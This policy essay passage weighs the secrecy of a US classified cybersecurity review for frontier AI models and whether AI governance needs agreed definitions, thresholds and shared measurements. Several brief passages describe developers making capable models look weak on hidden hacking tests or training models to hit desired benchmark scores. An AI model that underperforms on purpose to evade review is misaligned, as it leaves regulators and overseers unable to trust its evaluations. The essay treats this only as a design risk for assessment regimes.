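There are good reasons to keep the test itself secret. Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) notes that detailed benchmarks for offensive hacking could help malicious actors evaluate or improve their own systems. A developer that knew the questions could train a model to answer them correctly or incorrectly. Detailed results could also reveal which kinds of computer systems are easiest to break into.

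The case for hiding the threshold is weaker. Suppose the government announced that a model is covered once it can break into a well-defended company network without human help. A developer that wanted to avoid the review could make its model worse at hacking, as Moonshot did with Kimi, which the government should welcome. A developer that wanted to cheat by making a capable model look weak would need to know a lot about the test, and a general description of the threshold reveals little of that.

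De Mooy cites export controls as a precedent. For decades, the government has published thresholds, such as the length of an encryption key, while keeping its assessment methods classified. She would keep the hacking tests secret but publish the kinds of ability that trigger a review, along with a compute or capability screen to warn developers in advance. A key's length is much easier to state than an ability to hack, so the published criteria would be less precise, but they would still give developers more information than they have now.

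Hardly any of these reasons apply to the rest of the framework. Publishing the definition of "closed-source", the length of the review or the criteria for choosing partners wouldn't help anyone break into a computer. Forlini found it unclear whether officials were protecting national security or didn't want outside advice.

### Who loses from the secrecy

Without access to the rules, outsiders can't tell whether the NSA holds two companies to the same standard. *White House to Keep AI Regulatory Framework Secret*, a statement from the policy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, compares this with banking, where outside auditors need to know what counts as a violation. In September the group and more than two dozen others, from the left and the right, asked the White House to publish the framework. Their letter, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (Americans for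 Responsible Innovation, 2026), warns that governing an important technology without accountability would probably reduce public trust. The worry about unequal treatment is plausible because the administration was already fighting Anthropic in court over a separate matter when it restricted the company's models.

Developers can't easily challenge a decision either. De Mooy finds no stated grounds for extending the 30 days, no consequence when they run out and no appeal. She proposes that developers should be free to release a model when the 30 days end unless the government invokes a specific legal power. She also proposes that officials publish yearly figures on how many models they reviewed, how long the reviews took and what the results were.

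The other objection is that secrecy favours the firms that have seen the rules. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI commented on a draft. *The rules for reviewing frontier AI models are secret* (Stan, 2026) reports that the government largely left smaller and open-source developers out of the preview, although Forlini's sources saw some smaller companies at the August meeting. A firm that knows the rules can schedule a launch around the review, but other firms may learn about the review a month before they launch.

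This advantage is probably smaller than it sounds for the review itself, because Axios' sources expected many companies with less advanced systems to fall outside the framework. The choice of trusted partners matters more. About 100 organisations have early access, according to De Mooy. Nobody has published the criteria for choosing them, so a security firm without access can't find out what it would have to change to qualify.

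### Independent assessors

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), by Mingyan Liu, proposes a fix that would keep the tests classified. Liu reads the order as letting the NSA director both set the standard and decide which models meet it, with no outsider to catch mistakes. She would have the Defense Department appoint federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, as third-party assessors. These centres already have cleared staff, secure buildings and cybersecurity experience, and don't depend on money from AI developers. Government agencies would still make the final decision. Separately, the National Institute of Standards and Technology would publish criteria for trusted partners, based on what an organisation does.

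The research centres could well catch technical errors, though they would add some delay to a review that lasts at most 30 days. They would be independent of OpenAI and Anthropic, but not fully independent of the NSA, whose work they would be checking, because they work under contract to the Defense Department, which includes the NSA. They also couldn't tell the public much about what they found. Bearman suggests also letting qualified evaluators from outside government test the models, which would make the checks more independent but give more people access to dangerous models. The published criteria for partners would help a security firm or small developer shut out of the process more than either kind of assessor would.

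## Whether governance needs agreed definitions

If the White House published its hacking threshold, developers would know where the American government draws its line, but Brussels, California and the companies themselves would still draw theirs elsewhere. The Partnership on AI treated such differences as a problem when it set out to build a consensus in 2023. The argument for agreement runs roughly as follows:

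1. Laws and company policies attach duties to categories of models.
2. When a category is unclear, developers can't tell which duties they have.
3. When categories differ between places or companies, developers pay more to comply, firms can choose the lightest rule, and outsiders can't compare results.
4. Therefore, shared definitions would improve governance.

### Testing the argument

Legal duties usually depend on which category something falls into, but they don't have to. *Defining the scope of AI regulations* (Schuett, 2019) quotes the legal scholars Casey and Lemley, who think the law needs "rules that regulate unsafe driving behavior" and doesn't need to decide whether a partly automated car is a robot. A law against dangerous driving or fraud applies whatever tools the offender used. But laws on frontier models mostly require precautions before any harm occurs, so they have to specify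 in advance which models they cover.

Unclear categories leave developers unsure of their duties. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* describes the likely results: some companies do more than the law requires out of caution, others do too little and are punished, and the public gets less protection and more lawsuits. An American court can also strike down a law so vague that people "must necessarily guess at its meaning", as a 1926 Supreme Court decision quoted by Schuett puts it. But a legislature can fix this by writing its own law more clearly. The EU's threshold of 10^25 operations is clear to developers there even though California uses 10^26.

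Two rules that use different measures add much more to a developer's compliance costs than two rules that set different thresholds for the same measure. If both rules count training compute, the developer calculates it once and compares the result with both thresholds. If one rule is based on compute and the other on whether a model helps novices make weapons, the developer needs two separate assessments.

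Firms have less freedom to choose the lightest law than the argument suggests. A developer that wants European customers can't avoid the AI Act by moving to Texas. Firms have much more choice over voluntary thresholds, since they write these themselves. Agreeing on definitions can also leave every jurisdiction with the lightest rule. When New York adopted California's wording in March 2026, it dropped its own provision on distilled models, so its law now covers less.

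The best reason to agree on definitions is that they make companies easier to compare. Caputo and colleagues found that companies' different and sometimes incompatible risk tiers make it hard to see how much each developer adds to the total risk, or whose precautions work better. A clearer policy from any one company wouldn't solve this. The researchers also thought the variety had helped companies experiment, so they wanted a more standard approach that left some room for innovation.

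### How much disagreement there is

*Concepts in Advanced AI Governance* lists 101 definitions of 69 terms for advanced AI. That is fewer than one and a half definitions per term, so the variety comes more from the number of terms than from competing definitions of any one term. Some terms describe the form that advanced AI might take, while others describe the route to building it, its effects on society, or specific dangerous abilities. Someone who talks about "artificial general intelligence" and someone who talks about "transformative AI" may therefore not disagree. Problems arise when people use such terms interchangeably, which Maas finds they often do.

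Krafft, Young and colleagues (2019), in *Defining AI in Policy versus Practice*, looked for disagreement over the term "AI". They surveyed 98 AI researchers, then another 86, and compared the answers with 40 policy documents from governments, companies and non-profits. They sorted the definitions into those that compared AI with people ("simulating human learning") and those that described how well a system achieves a goal or reasons by rules.

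In the second survey, 65% of researchers preferred a definition that didn't compare AI with people, while 57% of the definitions in the policy documents did make that comparison. The gap isn't enormous, since about a third of the researchers preferred one that compared AI with people. The first survey found a bigger gap, but only 18 people had written a definition. Perhaps more worrying, 15 of the 40 documents made recommendations about AI without defining it.

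The researchers surveyed by Krafft and colleagues agreed more about examples than about definitions. Asked which of six technologies were AI, 93% included Siri, 80% included automated licence-plate readers and none included binoculars. They were divided only on the Roomba, a robot vacuum cleaner, which 60% considered AI. People can evidently classify most cases alike without sharing a definition. But earlier research had found that city officials didn't count licence-plate readers as AI, so agreement within one profession may not extend to the people who apply a law.

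Sun and colleagues carried out the largest of these reviews, on the terms "AI model" and "AI system". They searched three academic databases for papers published since 2012 in which a word such as "definition" or "taxonomy" appeared within four words of either term. They found 896 papers and kept 37 after screening. They also read more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents by hand, mainly from the EU, the United States and China.

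One review found 83 definitions of "AI system" and related terms, but only 43 of "AI model" and related terms. The definitions of "model" fell into two groups: some treat a model as the product of training, such as a set of weights, and others treat it as a representation of something else, as a weather model represents the atmosphere. The academic search covered only English. Many of the definitions paraphrase earlier ones, so the totals overstate how many independent views exist.

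### The OECD's definition and its descendants

The term "AI system" is a good test of what agreeing on a definition achieves, because Sun and colleagues trace most official definitions of it to the OECD. In 2019, the OECD's experts adapted their description from a standard textbook by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig. An international technical standard (ISO/IEC 22989) drew on the OECD's work in 2022, and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology drew on both in 2023. The European Commission also started from the OECD's text. The OECD then revised its definition with the EU's draft law in mind, and the final AI Act moved closer to that revised definition.

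*Lineage Entries*, by Custis, Walker and colleagues, independently describes the same family of definitions and adds the G20's AI principles, a Canadian government directive, a British white paper and President Biden's 2023 executive order to it. This family is probably as close to consensus as AI governance has come. It is useful in practice because a company whose product counts as an AI system in Paris can expect officials in Ottawa to see it in much the same way.

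The agreement also spread the OECD's confusion about what a model is. The table uses a self-driving car to show how the meaning changed.

| OECD text | What "model" means | In a self-driving car |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | A representation of the system's surroundings; a separate "operational logic" turns inputs into outputs | The car's internal picture of the road |
| 2022 | Still a representation in the text, but the diagram puts the model where the operational logic had been | The picture of the road, or the software that decides how to steer |
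| 2024 | A core component that makes inferences, but elsewhere also a representation, an input-output function or a rule for choosing actions | Any of these |

Each change had understandable reasons. The OECD wanted a simpler framework in 2022, and by 2024 it had to cover systems that choose actions without a separate representation of the world. Chatbots had also changed how engineers used the word "model". People call a language model a "model" mainly for historical reasons, and fine-tuning makes it represent its training text less accurately. The OECD acknowledges that "different interpretations of the word 'model' exist".

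The OECD deliberately left liability to national governments, so it could accept some ambiguity in its definitions, but the EU needs clear ones because the AI Act gives separate duties to providers of models and providers of systems. The Commission's 2025 guidelines didn't define "AI model" either, and Sun and colleagues report that it is still uncertain whether the Act covers some modified models.

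Copied definitions can also become outdated or be applied to something else, as American law shows. Congress adopted the OECD's 2019 wording in a 2020 law, but the OECD changed its definition three years later. The American version still refers to "human-defined objectives", which fits poorly with AI agents that set some of their own goals. According to Walker's entry in *Lineage Entries*, a 2022 law and a 2025 White House memorandum refer to an older definition from a defence law. The July text of the FRONTIER Act takes its definition of an AI *model* from the 2020 law, so the bill defines a model using the OECD's description of a system.

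It is unclear whether everyone should adopt the OECD's newer wording. Walker wants Congress to adopt it with some additions, but Margaret Mitchell of Hugging Face, writing in the same collection, argues that it uses machine-learning terms confusingly and is less suitable than the original.

Agreement worked reasonably well for "AI system", a broad term that mostly separates AI from ordinary software, but badly for "model", although the difference between a model and a system determines who has which duties. However, there is little evidence of damage so far. None of the three legal disputes that Sun and colleagues discuss depended on the OECD's wording.

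### Two disputes over models and systems

In one of these disputes, the two developers of AlienChat blamed another company's language model for their app's explicit text. The appeal court first heard the case in January 2026 and then adjourned to get expert opinions on the technology, according to The Star's *Jailed Chinese AI chatbot developers appeal in landmark pornography case* (2026). The dispute ended on 3 December, when the court upheld the developers' prison sentences, four years for one and eighteen months for the other, and changed the offence from producing obscene materials for profit to producing and disseminating them for profit.

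扬子晚报's *国内首例AI服务提供者涉黄案”二审宣判，法院改判两被告人犯制作、传播淫秽物品牟利罪，刑期未变* (2026), a Chinese newspaper report, gives more of the evidence from the original judgment. Besides rewriting the system prompts, the developers had used popularity rankings and rewards for creators to promote characters. Police examined 12,495 chat segments from 150 paying users and classed 3,618 (29%) as obscene. These came from 141 of the users.

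The distinction between model and system mattered here because everything the developers did was to the system. But the original court reached its verdict by establishing who had written the prompts and why, which didn't require an agreed definition of either term. Sun and colleagues think their definitions would have led to the same result and mainly made the analysis clearer, which seems right.

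By 2024, Clearview AI, an American company, had collected more than 50 billion photographs of faces from public websites. Its software turns each face into a list of numbers, sometimes called a faceprint, and compares new photographs with the faceprints in a database. Clearview argued that its facial recognition algorithm was a neutral tool, separate from the database. A settlement with the American Civil Liberties Union made the same distinction: it barred the company from giving most private organisations access to the database, but not from selling the algorithm on its own. Authorities in the EU, Canada and Australia decided that the faceprints were personal biometric data, and Clearview can't operate there.

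Agreeing on what "model" means wouldn't have changed these outcomes. Everyone could have agreed that the algorithm was the model and the database was part of the system, and still disagreed about whether privacy law protects a faceprint. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that differences in privacy law were the main cause, and that their definitions don't settle whether faceprints are biometric data.

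A shared definition would matter more if one company supplied a model, another built it into a product, and the law gave each different duties. If the second company adds a trained filter and the filter counts as part of the model, that company may have modified the model and taken on some of the first company's duties. Sun and colleagues support a proposal that each provider state in its documentation exactly where its model ends. This would help even without an international agreement.

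### Why communities define things differently

*Concepts in Advanced AI Governance* distinguishes three reasons for defining AI: to build it, to study its effects on society, and to regulate it. An engineer who measures progress needs a definition that gives the same result each time, even if it omits something important. A judge needs to identify who was responsible. An open-source developer cares about what users may do with a model and whether they can study it, while someone worried about catastrophes cares about the worst thing a model could help people do. These people can reasonably sort the same downloadable model into different categories.

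People who worry about different harms also define AI differently. Krafft and colleagues argue that defining AI by comparison with people draws attention to future machines and away from software already in use, such as licence-plate readers. In their 2019 survey, 83% of researchers considered discrimination relevant to AI, and 42% considered threats to humanity's existence relevant. AI that seemed hypothetical then is now in ordinary use, so a definition that covers future machines is easier to defend. But a definition meant to address discrimination would still need to include simple software that no law on frontier models would cover.

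Some disagreements over definitions are about money. In 2010 the US Department of Energy set efficiency standards for "small electric motors", which it defined as motors of a quarter of a horsepower to three horsepower. *Legal Considerations* recounts that a manufacturers' association sued, arguing that a motor of more than one horsepower wasn't small, and lost. Both sides understood what horsepower meant, but the manufacturers wanted fewer motors to fall under the rule.

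AI companies have similar incentives. A developer just above a threshold gains from a narrower category, while a large company that can easily afford audits may gain from a broader one that burdens smaller rivals. Maas cites research by Murdick and colleagues showing that the definition of "AI research" affects which country appears to be ahead, so a government official who wants more funding could also favour the definition that makes a rival country look strong. Better explanations won't end these disagreements, because the parties already understand each other.

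### Three objections to agreement

**Early agreement can lock in a mistake.** People know least about a technology when it is new, and by the time they know more, the rules are hard to change. For example, American officials kept raising the threshold in the export controls on supercomputers, but the measure itself eventually became obsolete. *Legal Considerations* reports that the controls were then ineffective at best for several years.

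Agreement makes definitions harder to revise, which weakens the usual reply that governments can agree now and revise later. A single government can change its own threshold, but if twenty governments have copied a definition, all twenty have to change it or their definitions will no longer match, as has happened between the OECD and the United States. Judging by past changes in the field, Sun and colleagues expect their definitions to last at least five to ten years. That is plausible for a description of weights and architecture, but it would be a very long time for a capability tier. Governments can therefore safely agree early on slow-changing vocabulary, but should be much more careful about thresholds.

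**One word can't serve every purpose.** This is true, and Maas doesn't try to find a single correct term. It is a reason not to force everyone to use one category, but people can still agree on what each category is called. Sun and colleagues propose that legal definitions follow technical usage where possible. If a law needs to cover something more, such as a recommendation system with no identifiable model, it should add that explicitly instead of stretching the word "model". If no existing word fits, the drafters should invent one.

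Lawmakers already separate some purposes in this way. The Center for Data Innovation points out that frontier laws aren't designed to protect privacy or civil rights, and that discrimination rules, such as Colorado's, apply to how people use a system. A bank's loan software can therefore fall under a discrimination law without being classified as a frontier model.

**Vague terms can make an agreement easier to sign.** The Bletchley Declaration didn't specify how close a model had to come to "today's most advanced" ones, and fewer than 28 countries might have signed if it had. Krafft and colleagues quote the computer scientist Philip Agre, who thought the lack of a precise definition of AI had probably helped the field "to grow, blossom, and advance". But they also report that disagreement over what counts as an autonomous weapon has been a major barrier in international talks on such weapons.

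The difference probably lies in what the parties promise. Countries can sign a statement of concern without knowing exactly which models it covers, because it doesn't require them to do much. A country that might have to give up a weapon will want to know whether the ban includes it. Vague wording is therefore a reasonable way to start cooperation, but it has to be made precise before it becomes an enforceable duty. The OECD's definition caused problems because legislators copied it from an agreement that required little into laws that imposed enforceable duties.

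Some lawyers reply that courts can deal with vague words, as they often have. Schuett answers that some terms are vaguer than others and that "AI" is extremely vague. Leaving the definition to judges doesn't remove the problem, since they would also have to produce one that is precise and practicable. Judges also usually rule after something has gone wrong, which is late for a rule about catastrophic risk.

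### Who should write and revise the definitions

Drafters can use Schuett's six criteria for legal definitions, which Maas also uses, as a checklist. Schuett derives correct coverage, precision and understandability from legal principles such as proportionality and legal certainty, so a law that badly fails on these may be invalid. Practicability and flexibility are only good practice. He found that existing definitions of "AI" included too much, left out too much and were imprecise, and that they clearly met only the flexibility criterion. He would define what rules cover by technical approach, use and capability, preferably in combination, such as "facial recognition systems for law enforcement purposes based on supervised learning".

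He was too optimistic in thinking that drafters could often define capabilities in yes-or-no terms. That works for whether a robot can move objects, but whether a model "meaningfully helps" a novice is a matter of degree. His sample definition of recursive self-improvement, an agent's ability "to iteratively improve its own performance", taken literally, covers a chess program that learns by playing against itself. The checklist exposes such problems well, but it doesn't specify how to weigh the criteria against each other or who should decide.

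In the United States, the main choice is whether to put a definition in a statute or in an agency's rules. A statute has more democratic legitimacy and is harder to challenge in court. An agency usually has more expertise and can act faster than Congress, although *Legal Considerations* estimates that an ordinary rule change takes from several months to several years. The agency has to publish a proposal, then collect and answer comments, and White House review can add months. At METR's recent rate of one doubling every 3.6 months, the length of the tasks that the best models can complete would grow about tenfold during a one-year rule change (2^(12/3.6) ≈ 10). Agencies can skip steps for good cause, as the Commerce Department did with a rule on chip exports in October 2023, and Congress can set deadlines or shorten the process.

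Courts have also made it riskier for agencies to fill gaps in a statute. The judges in the electric motor case found the law ambiguous and accepted the department's reading because it was reasonable. In 2024 the Supreme Court ended that practice in *Loper Bright*, so a court would now decide for itself which reading is better. If Congress wants an agency to define "frontier model", it should therefore say so explicitly.

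The statute should also give the agency enough authority. An agency that may only change the number of operations might be unable to switch to another measure if compute stopped being a good indicator of ability. But an extremely broad authorisation is legally risky, because the Supreme Court has been limiting how much power Congress can delegate on important questions. As a sensible compromise, the statute could describe the risks and the category's purpose, and the agency could set the measure and the threshold. Sun and colleagues likewise recommend a stable outer boundary in the main law, with detailed tiers in texts that officials can revise.

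The Center for Data Innovation would have the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation set the definitions, in consultation with companies. The Center for Data Innovation says it worries that legal definitions will drift further apart, but by its own account New York, Illinois and a federal draft all match California. The better argument is that these laws and the federal draft share a compute threshold that may become a poor guide to capability, and one expert body could correct it faster than several legislatures could.

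The proposal has two difficulties. Because the definition would be based on capabilities, officials would still need to use compute as a first filter, as Heim and Koessler propose, to warn developers before training. Consultation would also let companies that benefit from a narrow category argue for one. Officials could manage the second difficulty by publishing the companies' comments and their own reasons, which the government has not done for its classified hacking threshold.

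*Legal Considerations* suggests another kind of definition that an agency could keep current, based on what regulators don't yet know. American chemicals law works partly this way. The Environmental Protection Agency keeps a list of known substances, and anything not on it counts as new. Similarly, a "frontier" model could be one whose abilities officials don't yet understand, and it would leave the category as they learned more. Like a relative tier, this category would help officials choose which models to test, but not decide when safeguards can end, because a model would leave the category even if officials learned that it was dangerous.

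International standards can apply more widely than any one agency's rules, but they are better suited to defining terms than to setting thresholds. ISO/IEC 22989 took its definition of "model" from earlier standards. It defines a model as a representation of "a system, entity, phenomenon, process or data", which fits a chatbot poorly. If standards bodies take years to correct a basic term, they would probably struggle to maintain a tier for the best models. Some ISO standards are also behind a paywall, which is inconvenient for small developers and a more serious problem for citizens who want to know what a law means.

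### Shared measurements with different legal lines

Countries can also agree on how to measure something without agreeing on a threshold. For drink-driving, police forces measure blood alcohol in comparable units, but the legal limit is lower in some countries than in others. Few people think those countries need a shared definition of "drunk".

Vehicle automation also provides a precedent. SAE International, an engineering body, publishes a six-level scale, and Schuett notes that policymakers in the United States and the EU have adopted it. Each government can decide for itself what to require of a car at a given level.

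The EU and the American states nearly share a measure of training compute, since they all count operations and then apply different thresholds. Regulators would still have to agree on which operations to include, or two honest developers could report different totals for the same training run.

Agreeing on definitions of capabilities would take much more work. A shared test of how much a model helps people with biological weapons would have to specify the tasks, the tools the model can use, how many attempts it gets, whether its filters are on, and what the volunteers in the comparison group can use instead. Two companies that followed the same protocol could then publish comparable scores while keeping different thresholds. One might add safeguards when its model raises volunteers' scores by 20 percentage points and the other at 40, and a government could see which was more cautious.

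This would allow most of the comparisons that are the best reason for consensus, and developers would save money by testing once for several regulators. It would also leave room for reasonable disagreement about how much risk to accept, which Caputo and colleagues describe as a political question that companies now mostly answer for themselves. A government that chose a bad threshold could change it without asking anyone else.

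When many laws depend on the same test, developers have more reason to train their models to get the score they want, and a flaw in the test affects every country that uses it. Regulators could reduce these risks by using several tests for each danger, replacing them often, and keeping some questions secret while publishing the method.

Shared measurements also can't stop a government from attracting developers with a very lenient threshold. Governments that worry about this could agree on a minimum standard and remain free to be stricter, or apply their own rules to every model sold in their market, as the EU does. Neither approach works well for weights that a developer publishes in a lenient country, since people everywhere can download them. Agreement on the threshold itself is therefore most useful for open-weight models with dangerous abilities. It is also likely to be hardest to reach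 for those models, because the United States and China would both have to accept it.
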